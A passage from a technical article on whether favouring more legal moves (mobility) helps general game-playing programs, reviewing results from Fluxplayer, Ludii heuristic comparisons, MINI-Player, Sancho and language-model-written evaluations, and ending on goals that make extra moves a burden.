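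Schiffel and Thielscher compared Fluxplayer's results across types of game in more than 400 matches from the 2006 competition. Fluxplayer scored over 50% higher than its opponents in games where the goal involved a quantity. It did worse where the goal gave little guidance, but still had a slight edge over its opponents, perhaps because some of those games ended for lack of moves. Schiffel concluded that mobility seems to be a good heuristic in a wide range of games. The competition only loosely supports this, because the categories overlap, the opponents differed in many other ways, and no version of Fluxplayer played without the mobility effect.

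Search can also favour mobility without being programmed to count moves. Levinson describes an experiment by Donald Beal in which a chess program gave positions random scores and still played better as it searched deeper. If a player can choose the best of two random scores between 0 and 1, the result averages 0.67. With nine to choose from, it averages 0.9. The opponent chooses the lowest score, which averages 0.33 from two and 0.1 from nine. Minimax search therefore tends to favour positions where the player has many moves and the opponent has few.

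A program that scores positions badly enough may already have some preference for mobility, which complicates any comparison between programs with and without a mobility term. Levinson limits this point to games where mobility is relevant, such as chess.

### Trying both directions

Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone (2006), in *Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player*, left the direction open. Their program, from the University of Texas, looked in the rules for boards, pieces and quantities and derived features such as a piece's coordinates, the distance between two pieces, the number of markers of each type or an amount of money. For every feature it created two heuristics, one that maximised the feature and one that minimised it. If V is the feature's value on a scale from 0 to 1 and payoffs run from 0 to 100, they are

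- maximise: 1 + 98 × V
- minimise: 1 + 98 × (1 − V)

Both formulas give values between 1 and 99, so the program always ranks a certain win above an estimate and an estimate above a certain loss. Mobility was not on the list of features. If it had been, the second formula would have been almost the same as the Stanford course's focus heuristic.

The first competition included Nothello, a variant of Othello in which the player with fewer markers at the end wins, so it needed the minimising version. In later trials, a program that minimised its own markers won all 15 games against one that searched without a heuristic. Kuhlmann and colleagues estimated that a random player would have about one chance in 100,000 of doing so well. In Hallway, a race with walls, a program whose heuristic was to move its piece towards the far side also won all 15 games. In Farmers, a three-player trading game, a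 program that maximised its money won 11 of 25, too few to rule out luck.

These trials show that the program's list contained useful heuristics, but not that the program could find them, because Kuhlmann and colleagues chose the heuristic for each game using their own knowledge of the game. Nothello is also a less clear case of a reversed goal than it appears. Clune's remark that grabbing discs is bad play in ordinary Othello suggests that having few discs in mid-game might help in both games, and the trials did not include ordinary Othello.

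In the competition, the program had to choose its own heuristics. It gave roughly two dozen of them to almost 200 processes, which searched in parallel and suggested moves. If a process searched to the end of the game, the program took its move. Otherwise it preferred moves from deeper searches. Depth is a questionable guide, since a search can go deep using a heuristic that favors worse positions. Kuhlmann and colleagues acknowledged having no principled way to choose between heuristics, and suggested that the goal rules might help.

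David Kaiser's player Ogre used experiments to decide whether mobility mattered. According to Schiffel, its candidate features included relative mobility, piece counts, distances and several others. The program tried each feature separately in games against random players, kept those that seemed to help, and added them together with equal weight. Of all these programs, Ogre came closest to testing whether extra moves help to win the particular game being played. But a feature that works against random players may not work against good ones, and testing features separately missed any that were useful only in combination.

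## How often does maximising mobility win across hundreds of board games?

In 2021 Stephenson and colleagues tested mobility on its own, which the trials of Cluneplayer and Fluxplayer had not done. They gave one search program a single heuristic at a time and played the resulting versions against one another in 695 Ludii games. The version that maximised its legal moves had an average win rate of 57.75%, compared with 43.58% for the version that minimised them.

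### One search, 27 ways to judge a position

Ludii held more than 750 games at the time. The researchers kept those in which two or more players take turns and no information is hidden, including games with dice.

Ludii supplied 13 heuristics. Besides mobility, influence and material, they included the nearness of a player's pieces to the corners, sides or centre, progress towards completing a line, and the running score in games that keep one. Each heuristic was used by two players, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight. A negative weight scores positions higher when they have less of the quantity, as in inverse mobility. The 27th player used the Null heuristic, which gives every position a value of 0.

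Most of the list came from an earlier system, Ludi, where these measures had already proved useful in a range of games, so it is not very surprising that the positive versions did better overall.

Every player used alpha-beta search, which reaches the same decision as minimax but skips branches that cannot affect it. The search stopped after two moves, the player's own and the reply. In a two-player game with strictly alternating turns, it is then the player's turn again, so the program can count its own legal moves directly. Suppose move A will leave it 12 or 5 legal moves, depending on the reply, and move B will leave it 8 or 7. The mobility player assumes the more restrictive reply to each move, so it compares 5 with 7 and picks B.

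Null is a little better than a random player because its two-move search can find an immediate win or avoid an immediate loss. Otherwise it has no basis for choosing. A heuristic that counts moves can beat Null only if the count improves on two moves of lookahead alone.

In two-player games, each heuristic played against the others that applied to that game. In games with more players, it played against combinations of them. If there were more than ten possible opponents or combinations, the researchers drew ten at random. They ran at least ten matches against each, so every heuristic played at least 100 matches per game. It often played more, because it could also be drawn as an opponent for other heuristics.

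Some heuristics don't apply to every game. The score heuristic, for example, can't be used in a game without a score. In those cases the researchers assigned the heuristic Null's win rate, which pulls the averages of specialised heuristics towards Null's. A heuristic that applied to one game in ten and won 70% of its matches there would average only about 50.7%.

### Good on average, seldom the best

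| Heuristic | Average win rate | Games in which it was the sole best |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 62.09% | 181 |
| Mobility | 57.75% | 65 |
| Influence | 57.59% | 53 |
| Null | 48.52% | 0 |
| Inverse influence | 44.70% | 6 |
| Inverse mobility | 43.58% | 13 |
| Inverse material | 39.88% | 12 |

On average, maximising mobility does about nine points better than having no heuristic, and minimising it does about five points worse. Over 695 games, luck is very unlikely to explain gaps of that size, though it could easily explain the 0.16 points between mobility and influence. Stephenson and colleagues concluded that material, mobility and influence may all be good default choices when a program knows nothing about a new game.

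Maximising mobility may work partly because it preserves material. A player with more pieces usually has more moves, so a program that maximises moves will often keep its pieces too. The result for corners strengthens this suspicion. Preferring pieces near a corner had an average win rate of 57.27%, almost the same as mobility, and it is hard to believe that corners matter so much in hundreds of different games. That heuristic adds up a value for every piece the player owns, so it also rewards having more pieces. The researchers remark that material and mobility tend to combine well, which would mean that mobility contributes something material misses, but they give no figures for combinations.

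Mobility was the single best heuristic in 65 games (about 9%) and inverse mobility in 13 (about 2%), while material was best in 181 (26%). The count somewhat understates mobility, because influence is nearly the same measure and was best in another 53 games. The two heuristics rank positions alike when every move has a different destination, so which one scores higher in those games is a matter of chance. Together they were best in 118 games, or 17%.

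Line completion did worse than mobility on average, at 54.86%, but was the sole best heuristic in more games (73), presumably because it is excellent when the goal is to make a line and of little use otherwise. Mobility tends to help a fair amount in many games but is the best available heuristic in relatively few.

The negative versions deserve more attention than their averages suggest, because one of them was the sole best heuristic in 91 games, about one in eight. In those games, the best simple rule on the list was to have fewer moves, have fewer pieces or stay farther from the centre.

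Some of these first places must be luck. With 100 matches, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If 20 heuristics were equally good in some game, the one that finished first would typically show a win rate of about 59%. A few of inverse mobility's 13 first places could easily be luck, especially in games decided mostly by dice. So could some of mobility's 65, although its high average is separate evidence that it helps.

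Null's zero is weak evidence that it was never among the best heuristics. Any heuristic that didn't apply to a game received Null's win rate there, so the two would have tied and Null could not have been the sole best. In 43 games no heuristic was the sole best, and Null may have shared first place in some of them.

### In what share of games does mobility help?

For a claim about most goals, the share of games in which mobility does better than Null matters more than the average win rate. Stephenson and colleagues' paper doesn't report how many games those are, and the number can't be calculated from the averages. Their data is online in a repository named HeuristicPrediction.

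The published figures don't show whether mobility beats Null in most games. An average lead of 9.2 points could mean that mobility leads by 15 points in 80% of games and trails by 14 in the rest, or that it leads by 40 points in 30% of games and trails by 4 in the other 70%. In the second case, a program would do better without mobility in most games.

Another number in the paper allows a rough estimate. When the researchers used a heuristic's overall average to predict its win rate in each game, they were off by about 10 percentage points on average. If mobility's win rates vary about as much as a typical heuristic's and follow a bell curve, mobility would exceed 48.52% in about three quarters of the games. This estimate treats Null as equally strong in every game, which it won't be, and a wider spread for mobility would lower the figure. A figure of 70% or 75% seems more plausible than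 30%, but it is too rough to quote as a result.

### Choosing a heuristic from the rules

A program given a new game needs the heuristic that suits that game, which may not be the one that is best on average. Stephenson and colleagues tested whether the game's rules give enough information to identify it.

Ludii's game descriptions use ready-made concepts called ludemes, such as "Line" or "Sow". The language had 547 of them. The researchers recorded which ludemes appeared in each game's description, then trained a separate model for each heuristic to predict that heuristic's win rate from the ludemes present. They tested each model on a game left out of its training data, and repeated this for all 695 games.

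A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was the most accurate of the ten methods. Each tree bases its prediction on a series of tests, such as whether the game's description contains "Dice". The forest's predictions were off by 7.48 points on average, compared with 10.07 for always predicting the overall average.

The improvement was larger when the researchers used the predictions to choose a heuristic. They measured regret, which is how far the chosen heuristic's win rate fell below that of the best one for the game. A method that predicts overall averages always chooses material, and its regret was 16.62 points. Material averaged 62.09%, so the best heuristic for each game must have averaged 78.71%. The random forest's regret was 7.68 points, which gives an expected win rate of 71.03%.

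| How the program chooses its heuristic | Expected win rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always mobility | 57.75% | 20.96 |
| Always material | 62.09% | 16.62 |
| Random forest, from the rules | 71.03% | 7.68 |
| Best heuristic, known afterwards | 78.71% | 0 |

Even the weakest of the ten methods reached about 67.6%, so the benefit of choosing a heuristic from a game's rules doesn't depend on using one particular model. That benefit is larger than the 4.3 points gained by replacing mobility with material as the fixed choice for every game.

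Some of the remaining regret is probably unavoidable. The 78.71% comes from choosing each winner after the matches, so it includes the winning heuristics' good luck, which no method could predict.

The test was easier than handling a game unlike any in the training data, because Ludii contains many close relatives of the same traditional games, and leaving one out still leaves its relatives in. A method that predicts from the most similar games in the collection did nearly as well as the random forest, with an expected win rate of about 70.5%. A program facing a game with no close relatives might do much worse.

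A list of ludemes also omits how the rules fit together. In one game, a player might win by capturing every enemy piece and lose by having no legal move, while in another these two results are swapped. Both descriptions could contain the same keywords. The models can learn that games with certain keywords tend to favour mobility, but they can't distinguish between two games like these.

In *General Board Game Concepts*, Piette, Stephenson and colleagues (2021) proposed a richer description of games, using 428 properties that Ludii can detect, some directly from the rules and others by running playouts. Those that need playouts include the average length of a game and its branching factor, the average number of legal moves in a position. In Havannah, which can be won in several ways, 73% of random playouts ended with a loop and 27% with a connection, a split that the rules alone could not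 reveal. The researchers expected such properties to improve predictions of which player or heuristic suits a game, but had not yet tested this.

### Shallow search, weak opponents and repeated games

The 2021 figures are for programs that look only two moves ahead, so these programs rely almost entirely on the heuristic to judge what happens later. A deeper search would find more captures and threats directly. That might make counting moves less useful, or it might make it more useful by removing the blunders that now decide many matches. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

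The opponents were also weak. Thirteen of the 27 players had negative weights, and their win rates averaged only about 45%. Many played against their own interests, for instance by trying to have fewer pieces in games where pieces are valuable. A win rate of 57.75% against these opponents is not comparable to 57.75% against competent players. Null faced much the same opponents, so their weakness alone cannot explain why mobility did better, but it may have made the gap larger or smaller than it would be among good players.

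It is also unclear which games should count as separate. When Stephenson and colleagues arranged the games by the ludemes they share, two families stood apart. One contained 88 sowing games, related to mancala, in which players drop seeds one at a time around a ring of holes. The other contained 85 games with both dice and a fixed track, such as backgammon and snakes and ladders, where chance often matters more than the players' decisions. Together they make up a quarter of the sample. The other 522 games formed one large group, which the researchers thought probably contained further families.

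Each game counts equally in the averages, so a family with 88 recorded variants has 88 times the weight of a game with only one. This weighting seems unlikely to overturn the main result. If mobility scored the same 48.52% as Null in the dice races, its average in the remaining games would be about 59.0%. If it won 70% of its matches in the sowing games, its average elsewhere would still be about 56.0%. But the 695 games provide far fewer than 695 independent pieces of evidence, so small differences between heuristics, and percentages such as the 9% of games in which mobility was best, depend a good deal on which variants the Ludii team added. Whether the games represent goals in general is a separate question.

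### Later comparisons in Ludii

A newer set of matches avoids two of these weaknesses. Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues (2025), in *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing*, ran 29 alpha-beta players with different heuristics on 1,085 Ludii games. The players faced opponents using UCT, a form of MCTS, instead of one another. Each player had half a second per move rather than a fixed search depth, and played 100 matches in each game that suited its heuristic. A match that passed 500 turns ended in a draw for everyone still playing.

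With a time limit instead of a fixed depth, inverse mobility could also benefit from a narrower search, which the Stanford course cites as an advantage of focus. However, the published paper gives no win rates for individual heuristics, so it doesn't show whether mobility keeps its ranking against stronger opponents.

Many games have no single best heuristic. Two or more players tied for the highest win rate in 370 of the 1,085 games (about 34%), compared with 43 of 695 (about 6%) in the 2021 study. This is probably because most players in the newer matches either nearly always won or nearly always lost a given game. If several heuristics beat the UCT opponent every time, or none ever does, they tie. Counting only the games in which mobility is the sole best heuristic would therefore miss many games in which it wins every match.

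The raw win rates are hard to interpret because the alpha-beta player always moved first. *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games* (Soemers et al., 2024) compared 61 versions of Monte Carlo tree search on 1,494 Ludii games and found that the first player's advantage in random play was the best predictor of who would win. The paper did not test mobility, but its finding suggests that in some games a heuristic may look strong against UCT mainly because it moved first. Comparing two heuristics in the same game avoids this problem, since both moved first against UCT.

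The 2025 work mainly aimed to find the best player for each game with fewer matches. Its method gives the next match to the player whose result could most change the current choice. Suppose material has won 14 of 20 matches and mobility 6 of 10. The 95% confidence intervals for their true win rates are about 48% to 85% for material and 31% to 83% for mobility. Material could be 22 points worse than its current 70%, while mobility could be only 13 points better than that 70%, so the method tests material again. Averaged over a budget of 50,000 matches, it left 55.7% less regret than dividing the matches equally. Equal division would have given each game only 46 matches for as many as 29 players, far too few to find a heuristic that is rarely best but occasionally excellent.

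Savary–Kerneïs (2026) used the same matches in *Game-Specific vs. Generalized MCTS Approaches* to test whether fixed properties of a game, such as its board size and whether pieces can stack, predict which players will do well. The thesis describes the players as versions of Monte Carlo tree search, but they were the alpha-beta players with different heuristics. A random forest accounted for about 76% of the variation in scores, but a model could achieve much of that by learning in which games alpha-beta beats UCT, whatever the heuristic.

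Predicting the single best player was much harder. The most accurate model was right only 28% of the time, while always predicting material would have been right in 26% of the games in the 2021 study. An exact match is a harsh test because a third of the games have several equally good answers. But the model also scored only 0.09 out of 1 on a measure that gives every player equal weight, including those that are seldom best. This weakness is more serious because a program that can use inverse mobility benefits from it only if it can recognise the few games where it works best.

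Outside Ludii, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write heuristics for each game directly from its rules, instead of choosing them from a fixed list. The system repeatedly revised this code and tested it in matches, keeping the search method fixed to separate the heuristic's effect from the search's. A heuristic written this way could reward mobility, penalise it or ignore it, depending on the game. The benchmarks cover more than 400 games and other environments, but they compare search methods rather than the features in the heuristics, so they don't show how often the heuristics counted moves.

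## Does mobility help programs that judge moves by simulated games?

The Ludii programs looked two moves ahead and relied on a heuristic for everything beyond that. A program that plays simulated games to the end needs a heuristic less, because the game's goal rules give it a result each time. Counting available moves could still help the simulated players choose more sensibly. The developers of two competition programs, MINI-Player and Sancho, tried this, and neither program ended up relying much on mobility.

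### Why playouts replaced evaluation functions

Finnsson and Björnsson, who developed CadiaPlayer, explain in *Simulation Control in General Game Playing Agents* that a program using MCTS doesn't have to construct an evaluation function for each new game. A function built in a few minutes may miss what matters in the game, and at worst it makes the program pursue the wrong objective. A playout may be a poor example of how the game would really go, but its final result is always correct.

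If early playouts give a misleading estimate of a move's value, UCT's exploration allows later playouts to correct it. *Self-Adaptation of Playing Strategies in General Game Playing* (Świechowski and Mańdziuk, 2013) contrasts this with a fixed evaluation function, which keeps giving the same weak moves high scores if it doesn't suit the game.

Programs with evaluation functions remained competitive for a few years. *Specialized vs. Multi-Game Approaches to AI in Games*, by Świechowski and Mańdziuk, lists Cluneplayer as runner-up to CadiaPlayer in 2007 and 2008, and Fluxplayer as runner-up in 2009. From 2010 to 2013, both finalists used MCTS every year.

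### How a program can steer its playouts

Random playouts waste much of their time on games that no sensible players would play. CadiaPlayer won in 2008 with a remedy its developers named the Move-Average Sampling Technique (MAST). For each move, such as placing a disc in a particular corner in Othello, the program keeps the average result of all the simulated games that included it, whatever the position at the time. In later playouts it picks move *a* with probability

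P(a) = e^(Q(a)/τ) / Σ e^(Q(b)/τ)

Here Q(a) is the move's average result from 0 to 100, the sum covers all legal moves *b*, and τ controls how strongly the averages influence the choice. CadiaPlayer set τ to 10, so if the only two legal moves have averages of 60 and 50, it picks the first about 73% of the time.

Finnsson and Björnsson tested MAST in 300 matches per game against the same program with random playouts. MAST won 54.8% in checkers, 58.7% in Othello and 88.7% in Breakthrough, a race to get a pawn across the board. The Breakthrough result slightly overstates MAST's strength, since they had designed MAST to fix problems they saw in that game. A version that learned only from moves inside the search tree did much better in checkers (80.7%) but slightly worse in Othello (54.0%).

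CadiaPlayer's developers also tested a method that guides the choice of moves inside the tree, rapid action value estimation (RAVE). It gives a move a provisional value based on simulated games in which the player made the same move later on. After n visits to a position, the weight on this provisional value is

β = √( k / (3n + k) )

When k is 1,000, the provisional value has all the weight at first, half after 1,000 visits and about 18% after 10,000. This is a sensible way to use any rough guide, because the guide's influence shrinks as the program collects more results.

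MAST and RAVE learn from the results of simulated games, so the game's payoffs determine which moves they favour. A mobility rule favours the same kind of move in every game. A programmer can also use it to guide the simulations, but the program then needs a way to test whether the rule suits the game.

### MINI-Player's six strategies

MINI-Player, which Świechowski and Mańdziuk built in Warsaw, reached the final phase of the 2012 competition. In each playout it uses one of six strategies to choose its own moves:

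- **Random** picks any legal move.
- **Approximate goal evaluation** prefers moves that satisfy more of the conditions for the highest payoff.
- **Statistical symbols counting** prefers positions with more of the symbols, such as pieces of one colour, that were common in simulated wins and rare in losses.
- **Mobility** prefers moves that give the player an advantage in legal moves.
- **Exploration** prefers positions unlike the last three in the playout.
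- **History heuristic** prefers moves with the best average result so far, much as MAST does.

The mobility strategy scores the position after each possible move by adding up the player's lead over every opponent:

score = (M₀ − M₁) + (M₀ − M₂) + … + (M₀ − Mₖ)

M₀ is the number of legal moves MINI-Player has, and M₁ to Mₖ are the numbers its k opponents have. Against three opponents, each of the player's own moves counts three times as much as a move of any one opponent. In a single-player game, the strategy maximises the number of moves the player has.

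In turn-taking games, MINI-Player's mobility strategy only restricts the opponent's moves, unless the program makes a correction that the paper doesn't mention. It applies this formula to the position right after its own move, when its only legal move in GDL is the dummy move noop. M₀ is therefore always 1, and against one opponent the score is 1 minus the number of legal moves the opponent has.

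The strategy is also slow. In a position with ten legal moves, a random player computes one next position, while a mobility player computes ten and lists the legal moves in each. Świechowski and Mańdziuk therefore used mobility only for the first six moves of a playout and chose the rest at random.

Clune's program gave mobility less weight when the count was unstable. MINI-Player instead judges all six strategies by their results. Before each playout it picks the strategy *s* with the highest value of

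Q(s) + 5 · √( ln n / T(s) )

Q(s) is the average result of playouts with strategy s, T(s) is the number of those playouts, and n is the total number of playouts so far. This is the UCT rule applied to strategies instead of moves. A simpler alternative ranks the strategies and gives them 22, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1 of every 47 playouts. In a sample game of checkers, both rules gave about half of the first 20,000 playouts to the best strategy and about 5% to the worst.

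### Mobility against random play in nine games

Świechowski and Mańdziuk recorded the average result of each strategy's playouts in nine two-player games, just before the first move of a match.

| Game | Random | Mobility | Difference | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 48.8 | 64.1 | +15.3 | symbols counting, 78.5 |
| Free for All | 52.4 | 58.5 | +6.1 | exploration, 94.5 |
| Connect4 | 54.6 | 55.0 | +0.4 | history, 80.6 |
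| Pilgrimage | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 | exploration, 0.9 |
| Farming Quandries | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | exploration, 37.2 |
| Nine-board tic-tac-toe | 51.3 | 49.7 | −1.6 | goal evaluation, 71.8 |
| Cephalopod Micro | 49.1 | 44.3 | −4.8 | history, 57.9 |
| Connect4 Suicide | 54.1 | 49.0 | −5.1 | history, 59.2 |
| Pentago | 48.9 | 43.1 | −5.8 | goal evaluation, 75.7 |
| **Average** | **40.0** | **40.5** | **+0.5** | |

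Mobility did better than random play in four games and worse in five. Its average was half a point higher than random play's, but without checkers it would have been 1.3 points lower. Świechowski and Mańdziuk called mobility "clearly the weakest choice" because it never came first or second. Random play came second in four games.

In three of the nine games, counting available moves barely helps to tell one move from another. Pentago players place a marble on a blank space and then twist a quarter of the board, so the count is as uninformative as in tic-tac-toe. Connect4 players can choose any of seven columns until one fills up. The suicide version, in which making a line loses, has the same moves.

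Mobility's worse results in Pentago and Connect4 Suicide are therefore weak evidence about the value of having more moves than the opponent. They may come from the order in which the program tries moves with equal scores, or from chance, which can't be ruled out because the paper gives no margin of error for these averages.

Results in the other six games are also mixed. Checkers suits the strategy because capturing a piece usually takes away some of the opponent's moves, but three other strategies scored at least 75 there. In nine-board tic-tac-toe, the cell a player marks determines which board the opponent must use next. A player who wants to restrict the opponent sends them to the fullest board, which may be where they are most likely to complete a line. In Pilgrimage and Farming Quandries, both random and mobility playouts hardly ever scored any points.

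A high playout average doesn't guarantee good play, either. In Pentago, goal evaluation averaged 75.7 in playouts, far above random play. Yet MINI-Player scored 40% in Pentago matches against a plain version of itself that used the history heuristic but none of the other strategies. Świechowski and Mańdziuk acknowledge that success in playouts does not always carry over to matches. The averages measure how well a simulated player does against simulated opponents, not how well the playouts help the program tell good moves from bad ones.

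The full program averaged 51.4 in matches against CadiaPlayer, compared with about 40 for the plain version, and most of the gain came from the strategies. No test removed mobility alone. In the closest test, Świechowski and Mańdziuk built a version that tried all six strategies during the start clock and then used only the best one, which was never mobility if the rankings in the table held. This version scored 49.1% against the full program, so removing mobility and four other strategies weakened the program very little.

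### Why mobility did so well in Othello

Mobility looks much stronger in another experiment by Świechowski and Mańdziuk, in which they tested how often a playout should follow its strategy rather than make a random move. For each strategy, they chose a suitable game and played 300 matches at each setting against a basic UCT program with random playouts.

| Strategy | Game | Best score | Moves chosen by the strategy at that setting | Score when it chose every move |
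|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Othello | 85.17% | 85% | 68.17% |
| Goal evaluation | Checkers | 79.33% | 75% | 55.67% |
| History heuristic | Connect4 | 66.67% | 70% | 44.17% |
| Exploration | Farming Quandries | 62.17% | 80% | 34.83% |
| Symbols counting | Chess | 55.00% | 100% | 55.00% |

Mobility scored highest of the five. This result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the neighbouring settings scored between 79% and 84%, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

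The 85% result in Othello is compatible with the strategy's poor showing in the nine other games, mainly because of how the researchers chose Othello. They looked for games in which each strategy did well and then tuned it there, so 85% is close to a best case. Othello also suits a strategy that restricts the opponent, because a player who has to pass gives the other player an extra turn.

The two experiments also measured different things. The Othello figure comes from complete matches, while the nine-game averages come from playouts and don't account for computing time. If mobility playouts and random playouts have the same average result, random ones are better in a timed match because the program can run more of them. Mobility guidance has to improve the playouts enough to make up for running fewer of them. In Othello the guidance apparently did this easily, at least if those matches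 were timed like the later ones.

Even though the game suited mobility well, the program scored 17 points lower when it used mobility to choose every simulated move than when it used it for 85% of them. This is probably because the playouts repeated the same lines of play, which Świechowski and Mańdziuk mix in random moves to prevent. If the simulated player always makes the most restrictive move, the program never simulates what follows the others. Computing time doesn't explain the drop, since going from 85% to 100% adds less than a fifth to the time the strategy takes.

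### Sancho's test for useful heuristics

Sancho, the 2014 champion, used MCTS but added a heuristic when a quick statistical test supported it. During the start clock, it generated candidate heuristics and played thousands, sometimes tens of thousands, of random games. For each candidate, it calculated the correlation between the heuristic's value in a game and the player's final score. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. Sancho then used the candidates whose correlation exceeded a fixed threshold.

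When Sancho added a new position to its tree, any heuristic in use gave it a starting score, weighted as if the position had already been visited a number of times. Real playouts then gradually outweighed this score. The main benefit was preventing obvious blunders. In Breakthrough, programs that relied on MCTS alone tended to advance pawns to squares where the opponent could capture them, because the random opponents in playouts often missed the capture. A heuristic that counted pieces corrected this.

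Sancho's developers also wrote a mobility heuristic, which used the average number of moves a player had over the whole game. In a few test games it was better than no heuristic. But it was mostly useful in games where Sancho already counted pieces. In those games, piece counting alone worked better than mobility alone, and adding mobility to piece counting helped little. In June 2014, weeks before the competition, the developers had mobility switched off.

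As in the Ludii matches, material beat mobility, and mobility may have helped mainly by preserving pieces. The correlation test can't rule that out, because mobility would correlate with winning even if only the extra pieces mattered. But a few informal trials aren't enough to show how much mobility adds in general.

Unlike most earlier methods, the test could have detected games where extra moves are a burden, because the correlation in those games would be negative. The developers suggested reversing the mobility heuristic when the correlation was strongly negative, which would have amounted to what the Stanford course calls focus. They left this idea for later.

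### What general players use now

A program can also learn to evaluate positions by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero trained a neural network this way for chess, shogi and Go. Such a network could learn to give weight to mobility only in games where it helps. But the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this approach as less general than general game playing, because people have to design the network's input and output layers, while a general game playing program derives them from the rules.

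Training also takes too much computation for a collection the size of Ludii's. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games*, therefore train the program to recognise small patterns around a possible move. One pattern might match moves that complete a line of five pieces, and another moves that trap an enemy pawn between two of the player's own. The program learns a weight for each pattern, which makes the search more or less likely to try matching moves.

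In experiments on 33 games, a faster way of checking the patterns made the programs significantly stronger. Speed matters here, as it does with mobility, because slow guidance leaves time for fewer playouts. The patterns cover only a small area around a move, so they can't be used to count legal moves across the whole board. A program might still learn to favour a pattern that happens to free its pieces.

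Rautureau and Piette (2025) write in *CogniPlay* that Ludii relies on MCTS and expert iteration, a training method in which a fast learned player imitates the choices of a slower search and then guides that search. They propose using Soemers and colleagues' patterns to discard unpromising moves before the search begins. Their proposal has no separate mobility rule.

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model reads the rules and a few sample games, then writes a Python program that can simulate the game. MCTS runs its simulations with that program. The language model also writes several functions for evaluating unfinished positions, and the system picks the best through a tournament between them. This is a more direct test than Sancho's, because it measures how well the system plays with each function.

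The system matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose moves directly, in nine of ten games. But the written evaluations helped in only two of the ten and made no noticeable difference in the rest. Mobility is not an obvious heuristic for either of those two games. One is a negotiation game, and the other is a generalised tic-tac-toe, where counting moves is useless if players can mark any blank cell.

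Simulation often works well without a mobility heuristic. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that UCT using code written by a language model beat the same model choosing moves directly by 29 games to 1 in Connect Four. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) explains that MCTS can start playing as soon as the code is correct, with no further training. The code always includes a function that lists the legal moves, so adding a mobility rule would be easy.

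Move counts do reappear in the system of Li and colleagues, but with a different purpose. Their language models wrote new versions of MCTS as well as evaluations. The version they examined most closely multiplies its exploration constant by

1 + 0.05 × ln(number of legal moves)

With ten legal moves the factor is about 1.12, and with a hundred it is about 1.23. So the program explores a little more widely when a player has more choices, but it doesn't rate the position higher. Tests that removed this adjustment and three others, one at a time, gave mixed results, so it isn't clear how much the move count contributed.

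Programs still needed good evaluations even with a better search. Against simple settings of specialised programs, Li and colleagues' system scored between 32% and 41% in Othello, at most 10% in Go on a small board and at most 7% in chess. They concluded that search improves on the evaluation it is given but can't make up for missing knowledge. In nearly all the games they compared, search with the written evaluations also beat search with small neural networks they had trained.

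Some programs written for a single game still include an explicit preference for mobility. A 2026 example is the evaluation function for a disc-flipping game in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*. Mobility also did best for MINI-Player in a disc-flipping game, Othello.

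## Which rules and goals make extra moves an advantage or a burden?

MINI-Player's mobility strategy was strong in Othello but did worse than random play in five of nine other games. Either a game's rules or its goal can cause such a difference. A very small game shows the goal's effect on its own.

Whether extra moves help can depend on the goal alone. Suppose Red has three moves that only Red can make, and Blue has two that only Blue can make. The players alternate, each turn uses up one of the player's own moves, and the rules forbid passing. If Red starts, the moves go Red, Blue, Red, Blue, Red, and Blue is stuck. If Blue starts, they go Blue, Red, Blue, Red, and Blue is stuck again. So whoever starts, Red wins if the goal is to leave the opponent without a move, and Blue wins if the goal is to run out of moves first.

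Private moves occur in real games too. In Domineering, one player places dominoes vertically on a grid, the other places them horizontally, and the first player who cannot place one loses. Late in the game, the blank cells split into small regions. A column of two blank cells with no blank cells beside it is a private move for the vertical player.

The legal-move count can mislead because a column of three squares offers two legal placements but has room for only one domino. Suppose the vertical player has two such columns and the horizontal player has three rows of two squares. The vertical player has four legal moves to the opponent's three, but loses because they can place only two more dominoes while the opponent can place three.

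The number of moves a player has now is therefore only a rough guide to who will run out first. In the children's game Geography, players take turns naming a city that begins with the last letter of the previous one, and a player who is stuck loses. If the game is generalised to allow any rules about which word can follow which, no quick calculation can pick the winner in every position, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong.

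### Five ways a goal can depend on moves

The table sorts games by how their goals relate to the move count, with one real game for each type.

| Relation between goal and moves | Game | Measured result for mobility |
|---|---|---|
| The player who cannot move loses | Amazons | 49.0%, against 36.8% with a plain reward |
| The player who cannot move wins | Misère Domineering | none |
| Players must capture when they can | Checkers | 64.1 in playouts, against 48.8 for random play |
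| The goal is a race or a line, and the number of moves hardly matters | Breakthrough | 43.9%, against 39.0% with a plain reward |
| Every choice leaves the same number of moves | Hex | no effect possible |

The checkers figure comes from MINI-Player. The percentages for Amazons and Breakthrough come from Quentin Cohen-Solal's *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, which tested its cumulative mobility measure as a reward. Programs learned each game by playing against themselves for 48 hours. Some received a plain reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Others received a larger reward for winning with more moves than the opponent on average, for winning quickly, or for finishing with more pieces or points. The trained programs then played one another, and the results have a margin of error of about one percentage point.

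In Amazons, each piece moves like a chess queen and then blocks a square, so the board fills up until someone cannot move. The mobility reward raised the win rate by 12 points. A reward based on territory, the squares the winner could still reach at the end, did much better, with a win rate of 67.9%. Territory approximates the number of moves a player has in reserve, which decides the game, while the mobility reward averages over the whole game, including the opening, when both sides have plenty of moves.

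Some of the gain from rewarding mobility may have little to do with mobility, because programs may learn faster from any reward that distinguishes one win from another. The plain reward did worst in seven of the nine games Cohen-Solal tested, and in Amazons a reward for quick wins reached 60.0%.

Clobber supports this suspicion. A player moves by capturing a neighbouring enemy piece, and the last player to move wins. The mobility reward did well, at 53.5% against 43.7%. But each pair of neighbouring opposing pieces gives each side one move, so in any position both players would have the same number of moves, whoever's turn it was. The reward could only favour having many such pairs on one's own turns and few on the opponent's.

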